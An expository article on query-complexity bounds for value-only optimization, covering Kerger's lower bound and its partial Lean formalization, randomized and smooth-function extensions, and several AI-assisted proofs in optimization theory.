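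The same works in every direction. Let q be a point outside the ball at distance r from the origin, and let q° = q/r be the point where the line from the origin to q leaves the ball. Since f_W is a maximum of linear functions, its value at q is r times its value at q°. With the penalty, the value at q becomes

r · f_W(q°) + (r − 1).

The extended value at q exceeds f_W(q°) by (r − 1)(f_W(q°) + 1), which is never negative because f_W is at least −1 on the ball. So no point outside the ball has a lower value than the corresponding point on the ball's surface, and the minimum stays the same. One query to f_W at q° gives the extended value at q, so the extension requires no extra queries.

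The extended function can change by up to twice the distance moved, since f_W and the penalty can each change by up to that distance. Kerger halves the function to make it 1-Lipschitz again, which also halves every error. Suppose an algorithm finds a point where the final function is within ε/4 of its minimum. Before the halving, the value there is at most β + ε/2, and moving the point back to the ball doesn't raise it. The minimum of f_W is at most ε/2 below β, so the moved point solves the original problem to accuracy ε, with the same number of queries.

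| Step | What it achieves | Cost in accuracy | Cost in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into bins | Nearly equal minimum values | None | A factor of about 708 |
| Flooring | Exactly equal minimum values | A factor of 2 | None |
| Radial extension and halving | Functions on the box | A factor of 2 | None |

None of these factors depends on d or n, so the order of growth stays the same. The number of bins is so large partly because the continuous proof rounds its final error down. Without the rounding, 288 bins would be enough.

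### Ten binary variables

The heating plant has n = 10 and d = 100, so it has 1,024 fibers. The table gives the orders of growth without constants or logarithms.

| | With subgradients | With values only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 continuous variables | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 continuous and 10 binary variables | 102,400 | 10.24 million |

The factor of d for missing slopes multiplies the factor of 2^n for the yes-or-no choices. At an hour per simulation, 10.24 million queries would take nearly 1,170 years. If the ten yes-or-no variables were continuous instead, the query count would be only 110², or 12,100. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the count, about as much as increasing the number of continuous variables by 41 percent.

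The figures in the table are not proven minimums, and the explicit constants in the corollary are even weaker than those in the continuous theorem. At d = 100,000, the continuous proof gives a lower bound of about 2.1 million queries. Sorting reduces this to 2,987 for the hard bin, and ten binary variables multiply that by 2^9, or 512, to give about 1.5 million. An adversary could do better by using functions that ignore the binary variables, which still require about 2.1 million queries. The explicit mixed-integer bound first exceeds that at n = 11, when it is about 3.1 million, and it doubles with each additional binary variable.

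## What was checked in Lean, and what was not

Kerger formalized the first proof but not the refined one. He checked in Lean that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of d² exact function values, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an accuracy of order d^(−3). The lower bound in his preprint holds at an accuracy of order d^(−1/2), and he gives an ordinary written proof of it.

The two results are easy to confuse because both give the same growth in the number of queries. Kerger distinguishes them in the announcement and mentions the Lean check directly after the d^(−3) result. At least one online summary lists both ChatGPT conversations and the Lean code in one sentence, without indicating which proof the code covers. Other researchers cite the refined version. For example, Zhang and Zhang describe Kerger's result as a bound at accuracy βd^(−1/2) for a small constant β, which has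 not been checked in Lean.

### What follows from the checked theorem

An algorithm that meets a strict accuracy also meets every looser one, so the checked bound carries over, apart from constants, to the accuracy d^(−4) in Kerger's prompt and even to d^(−10).

The Lean theorem doesn't carry over to looser accuracies. It doesn't rule out an algorithm that comes within 1/√d of the minimum after about d queries and needs d² queries only to reach the tighter accuracy the theorem covers.

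One can extend the theorem a little by using functions that depend on only k of the d coordinates. Applied in dimension k, the theorem gives a bound of order k² at accuracy k^(−3). For this bound to apply at accuracy d^(−1/2), k can be at most d^(1/6), so the bound is only d^(1/3). For a million variables, k is 10 and the bound is about 100 queries, while the older first-order bound is about a million. The extended bound exceeds the older one only at accuracies finer than about d^(−3/2), which is one thousandth for d = 100.

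The checked theorem still proves a gap between value-only and first-order algorithms. At accuracy d^(−3), the centre-of-gravity method needs at most about 6.5 · d · ln d first-order queries, while a value-only algorithm needs on the order of d² queries, up to logarithmic factors. So for large d, an algorithm without subgradients needs more queries by a factor of nearly d. The refined theorem shows that this factor already appears at the loosest accuracy for which a first-order method needs order d queries.

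The refined theorem implies the bound at d^(−4) for every d ≥ 100 in its range, since 10^(−7)/√d and d^(−4) are both 10^(−8) at d = 100 and d^(−4) shrinks faster as d grows. But the Lean check of that bound doesn't verify the refined theorem, because the bound could hold even if the refined argument contained an error.

| Statement | Accuracy | Checked in Lean | What it rests on otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
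| Lower bound, first proof | Order d^(−3) | Yes | |
| Lower bound, refined proof | Order d^(−1/2) | No | Kerger's written proof, with Urysohn's inequality from a textbook |
| Upper bound for continuous problems | Order d^(−1/2) | No | Protasov's 1996 paper |
| Both bounds for mixed-integer problems | Order d^(−1/2) | No | The refined bound, Protasov's method and the transfer theorem |

Only the lower bound in Q = Θ̃(d²) therefore has a formal proof, even at accuracy d^(−3). A mistake in Protasov's analysis would not affect the lower bound, but it would leave the matching upper bound unproven.

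The mixed-integer corollary also depends on the refined accuracy. To give the hard functions equal minimum values, Kerger sorts them into bins half as wide as the accuracy ε. When ε is of order d^(−1/2), a fixed number of bins is enough. If ε were of order d^(−3), the same functions would need on the order of d^(5/2) bins, and dividing a bound of order d² by that number would leave no useful bound. The Lean theorem therefore can't be used in Kerger's argument to get the corollary.

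### Why the refined proof is harder to formalize

Kerger calls the formal verification of the refined proof a much larger undertaking, mainly because the available Lean libraries lack much of the advanced convex geometry behind Urysohn's inequality. Someone would have to prove the inequality in Lean before the formal proof could use it, whereas the written proof can cite a textbook.

Urysohn's inequality has a short proof on paper. The average of two convex bodies is the set of midpoints between a point of one and a point of the other. Averaging a body with all its rotated copies preserves the mean width and produces a body that looks the same from every direction, which must be a ball. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, averaging bodies of equal volume never lowers the volume. The ball therefore has the same mean width as the original body and at least as much volume, which proves Urysohn's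 inequality. A formal proof has to define an average over infinitely many rotations, show that volume behaves well in the limit, and have a formal version of the Brunn–Minkowski inequality to use.

Earlier Lean work in optimization has mostly helped with proofs that an algorithm works. *LongTails* (2026), a paper on a system for automated research in optimization, cites CvxLean, which formalizes ways to turn one optimization problem into another, and a formal treatment of convex analysis with convergence guarantees for first-order methods. The lower bound needs different mathematics because its adversary slices sets in hundreds of dimensions and tracks their volumes.

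At a finer accuracy, a proof can do without Urysohn's inequality. The refined proof uses it to find one direction in which many uncertainty sets are wide, so that many rows can move together. If a single row moves while the others stay fixed, the error is only of order d^(−5/2), but that is more than enough to defeat an algorithm that promises d^(−3). And for a single row, an elementary fact about volume is sufficient:

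1. After too few queries, some row still has an uncertainty set with a volume radius of at least 0.85τ.
2. Let D be the greatest distance between two vectors in this set. The whole set lies in a ball of radius D around any one of its vectors.
3. The set can't have more volume than that ball, so D is at least 0.85τ.
4. The adversary takes two vectors that far apart, and completes both matrices with the same vectors for all the other rows. By the product invariant, both functions fit the transcript.

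This sketch reuses parts of the refined proof, and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro's first proof may reach d^(−3) in a different way. But the sketch does show that the more elaborate geometry is needed for the coarser accuracy rather than for the d².

### What the kernel rules out

Lean turns a proof into a complete formal object in which every step applies one of a small number of logical rules. The kernel checks this object and rejects it if any step breaks a rule, regardless of whether a mathematician, a search program or a language model wrote the code. By Kerger's estimate, the model helped him with his Lean code for about four hours. A false proof that looked complete could have survived the model's audit and Kerger's reading, but the kernel would reject it.

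The kernel is itself a program and may contain bugs. According to slides from Lean (2026), the project deals with this by having several kernels. The reference kernel is written in C++, there are independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself, and anyone can build another and submit it to a public site. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

A more ordinary danger is that the author left a gap in the proof. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof, so that people can work on a long argument in any order. d3banjan (2026) points out in *Zero-Sorry Discipline* that code with this placeholder compiles without errors, and that other proofs can use the unproved statement and inherit the gap. A reader can find such a gap by having Lean list the axioms the final theorem depends on. The list should contain only standard axioms, such as the axiom of choice. If anything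 the theorem relies on is unproved, the list will include an extra axiom.

GPT-5.5 had kept giving Kerger arguments that were complete except for one lemma. In Lean, such an argument compiles if "sorry" stands in for the lemma's proof, and the gap shows up only in the list of axioms.

The same device could be useful for the refined proof. One could state Urysohn's inequality as an explicit assumption and have the kernel check everything else, including the new parts, such as the adversary and the comparison of minimizers. The formal theorem would then be conditional on a result that geometers have long accepted, and a reader would only need to confirm that the assumption matches the textbook statement.

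### What a reader still has to inspect

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement means what the paper says in English, since that depends on how someone wrote the definitions. Here is one way to define a deterministic algorithm that makes T queries in d dimensions, written for illustration and not taken from Kerger's code:

```
structure Algorithm (d T : ℕ) where
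  query  : (t : Fin T) → (Fin t → ℝ) → Ball d
  output : (Fin T → ℝ) → Ball d
```

The second line gives the rule for choosing queries. Queries are numbered from 0, so query t depends on the t real numbers received as answers so far. Each query is a point of the ball. The last line turns all T answers into an output, which can be any point of the ball. An arrow in Lean stands for any mathematical function, including discontinuous ones and ones that no computer could evaluate, so this definition covers the wide class of algorithms in Kerger's theorem.

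If "(Fin t → ℝ) →" were deleted from the second line, the code would still describe algorithms, but they would have to choose all their queries before seeing any answer. A lower bound for these algorithms would be a much weaker theorem, but the kernel would accept its proof too. The same would happen if the output had to be one of the queried points, or if the answers were yes or no instead of real numbers.

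"Ball d" also needs a definition, and a mistake in it is harder to see. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, measures distance on the plain type of lists of d real numbers by the largest difference in any one coordinate. The unit ball for that distance is a cube. With d = 100, it contains the point whose coordinates are all 1, which is at Euclidean distance 10 from the origin. Mathlib has a separate type for Euclidean distance. Choosing the wrong type changes both the domain and the meaning of "1-Lipschitz", even though the words "ball" and "Lipschitz" in the code still look correct.

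A lower bound becomes too easy to prove when the definition admits too few algorithms or too many functions. For example, if the definition of the function class left out convexity, the adversary could hide a dip in a cell that the algorithm never queried, and a bound far above d² would be easy to prove. An upper bound becomes too easy in the opposite cases, the worst being a definition that lets the algorithm see the function itself.

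For this reason, a formal proof of Protasov's bound would be useful beyond filling a gap in the table. If it used the same definitions as the lower bound, each proof would help check the definitions used in the other. Protasov's bound would be false, and so unprovable, if the definitions omitted convexity. His method also chooses later queries from earlier answers, so it would not count as an algorithm if the definitions required queries to be fixed in advance. Even a formal proof of a crude upper bound, such as d¹⁰ queries at accuracy d^(−3), would rule out a missing convexity condition for large d.

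*LongTails* fixes the definitions in a "Setup" before any search begins. The Setup specifies which problems are admissible, what information the algorithm receives and what counts as success. The guarantee is then a Lean proposition about an algorithm run with an explicit budget of oracle calls, so a program searching for a better bound can't get one by changing the problem.

Kerger's appendix gives the scope of his formalization in two sentences. *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) has an appendix that restates the results in the form that Lean checked, gives the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, and lists the theorems that the formalization leaves out. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports that its Lean project has 22 files with 7,384 lines. Separate files list ten public theorems and the axioms they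 may use, and a comparison program checks the finished proofs against those files. To find out what the project proves, a reader can start with the ten statements and the definitions behind them instead of reading all the code.

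## Later bounds: randomized algorithms, smooth functions and nonconvex functions

Kerger ends his preprint with four open questions. He asks whether a similar bound holds for randomized algorithms, and whether one holds at an accuracy that doesn't get finer as d grows. He also asks whether value-only algorithms still need more than order d queries when the function is smooth or strongly convex, and whether the logarithms between his two bounds are necessary. By November 2026, other researchers had answered the first two questions up to logarithms, and much of the third.

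### Why random choices might have helped

A lower bound for deterministic algorithms does not always hold for randomized ones. Suppose 50 of 100 boxes contain a prize. If a searcher opens the boxes in a fixed order, someone who knows the order can put the prizes in the last 50 boxes, so the searcher has to open 51. A searcher who picks boxes at random finds a prize after about two boxes on average, wherever the prizes are.

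Kerger's resisting oracle builds the hard function around the queries of one particular run. A randomized algorithm makes different queries in each run, so a function that is hard for one run may be easy for the next. A lower bound for randomized algorithms therefore needs a single function that is hard for most runs.

Zhang and Zhang, with two colleagues at Peking University, proved such a bound in the same month as Kerger and independently of him. In their model, an algorithm must return an ε-accurate point with probability at least 1/2, whichever function in the class it faces. The number of queries T it needs satisfies

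T ≥ c · d · min(d, 1/ε²) / log(min(d, 1/ε²))

for every sufficiently large d and every ε below a fixed constant.

### Yao's principle

To prove this, Zhang and Zhang use a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977. A randomized algorithm draws a random seed and then follows fixed rules, so each seed turns it into a deterministic algorithm. Suppose there is a fixed distribution of functions on which every deterministic algorithm fails with probability at least 3/4. Then the randomized algorithm also fails with probability at least 3/4 on a function drawn from that distribution, because it does so for every seed. This probability is an average over the functions, so there must be at least one function on which the randomized algorithm fails with probability at least 3/4.

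One can therefore prove the bound by finding a distribution of functions on which every deterministic algorithm with too few queries usually fails. The distribution has to be the same for all algorithms, so Kerger's adversary doesn't supply one.

### Random functions with a hidden sum

Zhang and Zhang draw k random vectors a₁, …, a_k in d-dimensional space, with k at most d/16. Each has normally distributed coordinates, scaled so that its length is usually close to 1 and never more than 2. The function is

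f(x) = max over i ≤ k of ⟨aᵢ, x⟩.

Like Kerger's functions, it is a maximum of linear pieces with hidden slopes. But the number of pieces does not depend on d, and the whole slope of each piece is hidden.

In high dimensions, independent random vectors are almost perpendicular. If the k vectors were perpendicular unit vectors, the minimum of f would be −1/√k, at the point of the ball opposite their sum. For the random vectors, the minimum is at most −1/(4√k) with probability at least 7/8.

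Let s = a₁ + … + a_k be the hidden sum. The highest piece is at least as high as the average piece, so

f(x) ≥ ⟨s, x⟩/k for every x in the ball.

An algorithm can get well below zero only with a point x whose inner product with s is large and negative. The length of s is about √k, and a point of length 1 chosen without any information about s has an inner product with it of only about √(k/d) in size. For k = 100 and d = 100,000, the length is 10 and the inner product is about 0.03 in size. To reach the height −0.025, the inner product must be −2.5 or lower.

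### How much one value reveals about the sum

The proof measures the algorithm's information about s by the posterior mean of s, which is the average of s over all the functions that still fit the answers, weighted by their probability. Before the first query this mean is zero, because every direction is equally likely. To lean strongly against s, the algorithm needs a posterior mean of length comparable to √k.

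A rough calculation for the first query shows why progress is slow. If the query x has length 1, the k numbers √d · ⟨aᵢ, x⟩ behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the largest is usually of order √log k. The answer shows that one vector has this scaled inner product with x and that the others have smaller ones. The expected sum moves by a distance of at most order √log k in these scaled units, so without the scaling the squared distance is at most of order (log k)/d.

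Later queries are harder to analyse because the earlier answers have cut the distribution of each hidden vector into an irregular shape. The vectors stay independent because Zhang and Zhang record which piece is highest along with each value. Each vector's distribution also still falls away from its peak at least as fast as a normal curve. Zhang and Zhang use these two properties to prove their main technical result, that the limit of order log k holds for every query, however the algorithm chooses it.

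The posterior mean already averages over all possible next answers, so the expected movement from the next query is zero. The movements are therefore uncorrelated, as in a random walk, and their expected squared lengths add up. After T queries, the expected squared length of the posterior mean is at most a constant times T · log(ek)/d. The algorithm needs a squared length of order k, so T must be at least of order dk/log k.

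The algorithm could also return a good point by luck, because s usually differs from its posterior mean. But in any direction the algorithm can choose based on its answers, this difference is only of order √(k/d), too small to help when d is large.

With k = 100, the minimum of f is usually −0.025 or lower. If the algorithm makes too few queries, then with probability at least 3/4, the minimum is that low and the value of f at the algorithm's point is no lower than about −0.003. The theorem follows from setting k to a small constant times min(d, 1/ε²) and applying Yao's principle.

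### What follows for deterministic algorithms

The theorem also covers deterministic algorithms, which are randomized algorithms that ignore their seed. At ε = d^(−1/2), both terms in min(d, 1/ε²) equal d, so deterministic algorithms need on the order of d²/log d queries. Kerger had proved the same growth with an adversary that follows one run, whereas this proof averages over a fixed distribution, so an error in one argument would not invalidate the other. Unlike Kerger's proof, the theorem assumes that the algorithm's rules are Borel measurable, a technical condition met by any rule a program could carry out.

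The new theorem also applies when ε is any constant multiple of d^(−1/2). If ε = b/√d, then min(d, 1/ε²) is d when b is at most 1 and d/b² when b is larger, so the bound is of order d²/log d for any fixed b. Kerger's theorem covers only b up to 10^(−7). His family of functions is limited by a point that is accurate enough without any queries once ε is too large. The random functions have no such point, because the downhill direction isn't known in advance.

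With the constants in Zhang and Zhang's proof, the argument for 1-Lipschitz functions works for ε up to about 0.01 and d of at least about 22,700. For a million variables, Kerger's theorem applies only at accuracies of 10^(−10) or finer.

The bound at coarse accuracies answers Kerger's second question. When ε stays fixed as d grows, the number of queries a value-only method needs grows in proportion to d, up to logarithms, while the number for subgradient descent doesn't depend on d. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.005, ignoring constants and logarithms, a first-order method needs 40,000 queries and a value-only method needs 40 billion. The randomized two-point method reaches this count, so the bound is nearly tight.

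For deterministic algorithms, some of the gap remains at coarse accuracies. The two-point method relies on random directions, and the only deterministic upper bound that Zhang and Zhang list is Protasov's, of order d². In the same example, Protasov's bound is a trillion queries, while the lower bound is 40 billion. At accuracies of order d^(−1/2) or finer, randomized algorithms can reduce the number of queries by at most logarithmic factors.

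### Smooth and strongly convex functions

A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. It is μ-strongly convex if its graph rises above each tangent plane by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. The ratio κ = β/μ is the condition number. For f(x₁, x₂) = (βx₁² + μx₂²)/2, the level curves are ellipses √κ times as long as they are wide, so the graph is a long, narrow valley when κ is large.

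Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization*, studied deterministic algorithms for functions with both properties. The algorithm may query a ball of radius R, and the minimizer lies in the ball of half that radius. Let A = βR²/ε, which grows as the required accuracy gets finer. For large d and A, the number of queries N satisfies

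c · d · min(√A, √κ, (d/log(ed))^(1/3)) ≤ N ≤ C · d · min(√A, √κ · (1 + log₊(A/κ))),

where log₊ is the logarithm, or zero if the logarithm is negative.

The upper bound again comes from an accelerated gradient method that estimates each gradient from d + 1 values and needs on the order of √A steps. If the function is also strongly convex, the method can reduce the error by a constant factor roughly every √κ steps.

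The proof of the lower bound needs a new kind of hard function, because the maximum of linear pieces has kinks. Smoothing them can ruin the adversary's strategy. The usual smooth substitute for a maximum, log(e^(y₁) + … + e^(y_m)), depends on every piece at every point, so one exact value could reveal something about all of them.

Wu and colleagues hide m perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_m and start from

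g(x) = max over i ≤ m of (⟨uᵢ, x⟩ − 8ρi), with a small ρ > 0.

Each piece is lowered by 8ρ relative to the one before it. If the inner products from the j-th onward all lie between −ρ and ρ, piece j is at least 6ρ higher than any later piece. The researchers smooth g with the Moreau envelope, which, applied to |x|, would turn the tip into a short parabola and only shift the straight sides by a constant. Under this smoothing, a piece that lies far enough below another has no effect at all on the value, so in this case no digit of the answer depends on the later directions.

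The adversary handles the queries in blocks of about d/4. Only after the j-th block does it choose the direction uⱼ, which is perpendicular to every query in that block and nearly perpendicular to all earlier ones. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of d queries for each direction, and an algorithm that makes fewer than dm/8 queries has an error of at least βR²/(131,072m²). Choosing m in proportion to √A gives a bound of order d√A. The hard function is also strongly convex, with κ = 4,096m², which gives the bound of order d√κ.

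The lower bound has a cube root because the proof keeps new directions nearly perpendicular to old queries. This works only while m³ log(ed) is at most a constant times d, where m is the number of hidden directions and d is the number of variables. If that constant were 1, a million variables would allow about 40 hidden directions.

If min(A, κ) is at most (d/log(ed))^(2/3), about 1,700 for a million variables, the two bounds differ by at most a factor of 1 + log₊(A/κ). They match up to constants when A is at most κ or when ε is a fixed fraction of μR². When A and κ both exceed that threshold, Wu and colleagues leave open how the required number of function values grows. The easiest case is κ = 1, where the function must be a quadratic with the same curvature in every direction. Then d + 1 function values always determine the minimizer, and at fine accuracies the algorithm needs at least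 d − 1.

The answer to Kerger's third question therefore depends on how κ and the relative accuracy change with d. If both stay fixed, the number of function evaluations grows only in proportion to d. The algorithm still needs on the order of d evaluations for each gradient, but the number of gradients no longer grows with d. If κ grows as fast as (d/log(ed))^(2/3) and the accuracy is fine enough, the lower bound is of order d^(4/3), up to logarithms.

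### Very fine accuracies and comparisons

The companion paper, *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization*, uses the same hidden chain for functions that are smooth but need not be strongly convex. Its upper and lower bounds are both of order d√A until A reaches about (d/log(ed))^(2/3), after which the lower bound stops growing. *Colombo* (2026), a November report from the same project, says that a preprint submitted on September 29 gave matching bounds for randomized algorithms over a wider range of accuracies.

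*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026), also from November, uses a lower bound of this kind by Dorn and colleagues. The bound is of order d√A until A reaches d², and d² beyond that. So for smooth convex functions, the lower bound is again quadratic in d at very fine accuracies, even for randomized algorithms.

The same paper studies an oracle that returns only which of two points has the lower value. Two function values determine the answer, so an algorithm that makes T comparisons can be replaced by one that uses 2T values. The lower bound for values therefore also applies to comparisons, up to a factor of 2. The paper gives a comparison method that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors for A up to d², and an earlier cutting-plane method does so for larger A. For smooth convex functions, having exact values instead of comparisons thus reduces the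 number of queries needed by at most logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the comparisons are always correct.

For strongly convex functions that need not be smooth, *Colombo* reports upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors in every dimension. The bounds hold even when the Lipschitz constant L is only slightly above μR. At L = μR, only one function on the ball, up to an additive constant, satisfies both the strong convexity and Lipschitz conditions, so an algorithm could return its minimizer without any queries.

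### The automated system behind the September papers

Wu and colleagues state that an internal automated research system, powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out nearly the entire research process for their paper. The companion paper includes the same statement and gives the system's name, Colombo. The system also audited both manuscripts with the help of Lean. The researchers then reviewed and approved the mathematical claims, and take responsibility for the papers. They planned to release the full audit report later, so the papers alone don't show which statements Lean checked.

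Three of the four people who wrote the July paper on randomized algorithms also worked on the September papers. Unlike the September papers, the July paper has no statement about AI next to its abstract, but this doesn't show whether its authors used AI.

### Nonconvex functions and the price of determinism

A nonconvex function may have many local minima, and finding the lowest can take an enormous number of queries. Researchers therefore usually look for an approximate stationary point, where the gradient has length at most ε. Suppose the function is β-smooth and its value at the starting point is at most Δ above its lowest value. While the gradient is longer than ε, a suitable gradient step lowers the function by at least ε²/(2β), so the method takes at most 2βΔ/ε² such steps. With S = βΔ/ε², a first-order method needs on the order of S queries, and a method that estimates each gradient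 from function values needs on the order of dS.

In *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, Xia and Yuan (2026) proved that even randomized value-only algorithms need on the order of dS exact values, provided that d is somewhat larger than S. Separate lower bounds of order d and S would show only that an algorithm needs the larger of the two, because it might learn the useful directions once and reuse them.

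In *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Yuxing Peng, Zhiqing Tang and Weijia Jia study functions with little total curvature. A function's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, describes its curvature at a point, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Peng, Tang and Jia assume that one fixed matrix with trace at most βE limits the upward curvature wherever the function is below its starting value. At most E directions can then have the full curvature β at once, and E is at most d.

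The "price of determinism" is the number of queries the best deterministic algorithm needs, divided by the number the best randomized one needs. If ES is at most d, the paper proves that

- randomized algorithms need on the order of ES values, with matching bounds
- deterministic algorithms need on the order of d · min(S, √(ES)) values, up to a factor of √log(e + S).

Deterministic methods therefore need on the order of d/(E + √(ES)) times as many values as randomized methods, up to the same factor. For d = 1,000,000, E = 4 and S = 100, by the paper's explicit bounds, a randomized method needs at most about 7,400 values, while every deterministic method needs at least a million.

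The randomized method uses two function values to measure the slope along a random direction, then takes a step along that direction. How far it can step without overshooting depends on the curvature along the direction, which on average equals the trace, at most βE. If the gradient is g, a step of the right length lowers the function by about ‖g‖²/(2β(E + 2)) on average. The method therefore needs about 2(E + 2)S steps, with no explicit dependence on the dimension d.

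A deterministic method has to find the important directions first, and an adversary can hide each of them for about d/2 queries. The limit on curvature determines how many it can hide. An efficient search follows each new direction until the function stops falling fast enough, and by then the function has dropped by at least ε² divided by ten times the curvature along that direction. Since the curvatures of perpendicular directions add up to at most βE, n such directions lower the function by at least n²ε²/(10βE). The total drop can't exceed Δ, so n is at most of order √(ES).

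The researchers also ran the methods on test functions with 100,000 variables. Two methods that use random directions reached the target after 38 and 77 function values. The deterministic search that reuses directions needed 200,009, and a method that estimates each gradient one coordinate at a time needed 600,001.

These results are relevant to methods that fine-tune language models using only values of the loss, which saves memory. Such methods work even though the models have a huge number of parameters, and a common explanation is that the loss has little total curvature. During one fine-tuning run of this kind with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, Peng, Tang and Jia estimated that the local counterpart of E was below 15,000. Their theorem requires a single matrix that works for the whole region where the loss is below its starting value, so local measurements support the explanation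 but don't prove that the theorem applies.

Programs often generate random directions from a stored seed, so a run with a fixed seed is deterministic. The researchers used the seed to build a function whose only important direction was perpendicular to every query of the run, and the run never reached its target. With new seeds, the same method succeeded in 17 to 20 of 20 attempts. A training loss doesn't depend on the seed in this way, so the lower bound for deterministic methods gives little reason to worry about ordinary seeded runs.

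Without the limit on curvature, randomness no longer changes the growth rate. Peng, Tang and Jia prove that deterministic algorithms need at least dS/500 values when S is at most d/log(ed), and Xia and Yuan prove a bound of order dS for randomized algorithms when d is large enough. Xia and Yuan's proof needs different hard functions, because a randomized method can minimize each function in the deterministic proof with only about d√S values, up to logarithmic factors.

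Peng, Tang and Jia formalized three of their main results in Lean 4: the bounds on the number of queries randomized algorithms need, the bounds for deterministic algorithms, and a corollary for the range where both pairs of bounds match up to constants. They did not formalize the bound of dS/500. They used OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude to help develop and check the proofs, write the Lean code, program the experiments and edit the text.

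### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last four rows are about finding a stationary point, and the others are about finding a point with nearly the lowest value.

| Functions | Algorithms | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz convex, ε at most 10^(−7)/√d | Deterministic | d² | d² |
| Lipschitz convex, ε above d^(−1/2) | Deterministic | d/ε² | d² |
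| Lipschitz convex, ε below a fixed constant | Randomized | d · min(d, 1/ε²) | d · min(d, 1/ε²) |
| Smooth convex | Randomized | d · min(d, √A) | d · min(d, √A) |
| Smooth and strongly convex | Deterministic | d · min(√A, √κ, d^(1/3)) | d · min(√A, √κ) |
| Smooth nonconvex, S well below d | Deterministic | dS | dS |
| Smooth nonconvex, S well below d | Randomized | dS | dS |
| Smooth nonconvex, curvature limit E, ES at most d | Deterministic | d · min(S, √(ES)) | d · min(S, √(ES)) |
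| Smooth nonconvex, curvature limit E, ES at most d | Randomized | ES | ES |

Kerger's question about logarithms is still open. At an accuracy of order d^(−1/2), his lower bound and Protasov's upper bound differ by a factor of order log³ d, which is about 2,600 for a million variables. For randomized algorithms, the factor is only of order log d, or about 14, because the two-point method needs on the order of d² values at that accuracy, with no logarithmic factor.

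## Other AI-assisted proofs in optimization, and whose result this is

Between August 2025 and June 2026, ChatGPT models supplied the main argument for at least three other results in optimization theory. These concern the step size of gradient descent, the convergence of Nesterov's accelerated method, and the number of gradients needed to find a stationary point of a nonconvex function. In each case, as in Kerger's, a person chose the problem and checked the proof, but how much they guided the model between those steps varied widely.

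### A better step size from a two-sentence request

Gradient descent repeats the step xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ) with a fixed step size η. If f is convex and L-smooth, the method converges for every η below 2/L. In 2025, researchers asked a new question about the method: for which step sizes does each step lower f by no more than the step before it? In the first version of their paper, they proved that this holds for η up to 1/L and can fail for η above 1.75/L. In the second version, they closed the gap by proving that it holds for all η up to 1.75/L.

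*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, used the two versions as a test on August 20, 2025. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and a two-sentence prompt asking it to improve the step-size condition without adding assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, the model returned a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L.

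The proof is short. Write gₖ for the gradient at xₖ, Δ for the change gₖ₊₁ − gₖ, and Dₖ for the amount by which the step from xₖ lowers f. It combines three standard inequalities:

1. Dₖ ≥ η⟨gₖ₊₁, gₖ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²/(2L)
2. Dₖ₊₁ ≤ η‖gₖ₊₁‖²
3. −η⟨gₖ, Δ⟩ ≥ ‖Δ‖²/L

Subtracting the second from the first and then applying the third gives

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η) · ‖Δ‖².

The right-hand side is never negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so the drops never grow.

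Bubeck checked the proof by hand. He also read the model's reasoning to check that it had not searched the web, where it could have found the second version. GPT-5 Pro's argument resembles a tidier form of the first version's argument, while the human proof of 1.75/L depends on a clever weighting of several inequalities. Bubeck thinks some experts could have found the improvement to 1.5/L within hours, and most within a few days. He and his colleagues list the 1.5/L result as a rediscovery, since a better result already existed. They add that OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for a few hours, derived 1.75/L without seeing the first version.

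### Nesterov's method, after many wrong arguments

Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method adds momentum to gradient descent. After k steps, the function value is within order 1/k² of the minimum, compared with 1/k for gradient descent. But it was unknown whether the points themselves converge. If a function has a flat bottom, its values could approach the minimum while the points keep drifting along it. Jang and Ryu (2025) proved in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that the points converge to a single minimizer. They found the proof with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025.

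They started with a continuous version of the method, in which a point X(t) moves according to the equation

Ẍ + (3/t)Ẋ + ∇f(X) = 0.

The second term acts like friction that weakens over time. Suppose the path keeps coming back close to two minimizers, a and b. For any minimizer z, the energy

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − min f) + ½‖tẊ + 2(X − z)‖²

never increases and is never negative, so it converges. The crucial step is to subtract E_b from E_a. Most terms cancel, and the difference h(t) = ‖X − a‖² − ‖X − b‖² satisfies

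t · h′ + 2h = E_a − E_b.

The right-hand side converges, so h does too. But h is close to −‖a − b‖² whenever X is near a, and close to +‖a − b‖² whenever X is near b. Both can be true in the long run only if a and b are the same point.

The model found this only after repeated attempts, and Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80 percent of the arguments it produced were wrong. They discarded those, kept a consistent set of established facts, turned promising ideas into new prompts, and decided when an approach was exhausted. They then asked the model to adapt the continuous-time proof to Nesterov's original algorithm, and are confident they could have done that part themselves in a day or two.

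Jang and Ryu checked the results by hand but missed an error in an earlier version of the paper. That version also claimed partial results for weaker friction, where a number between 1 and 3 replaces the 3 in the equation. The error invalidated the whole argument for these partial results. Jang and Ryu explain that they had checked this part less carefully because it was not the main result.

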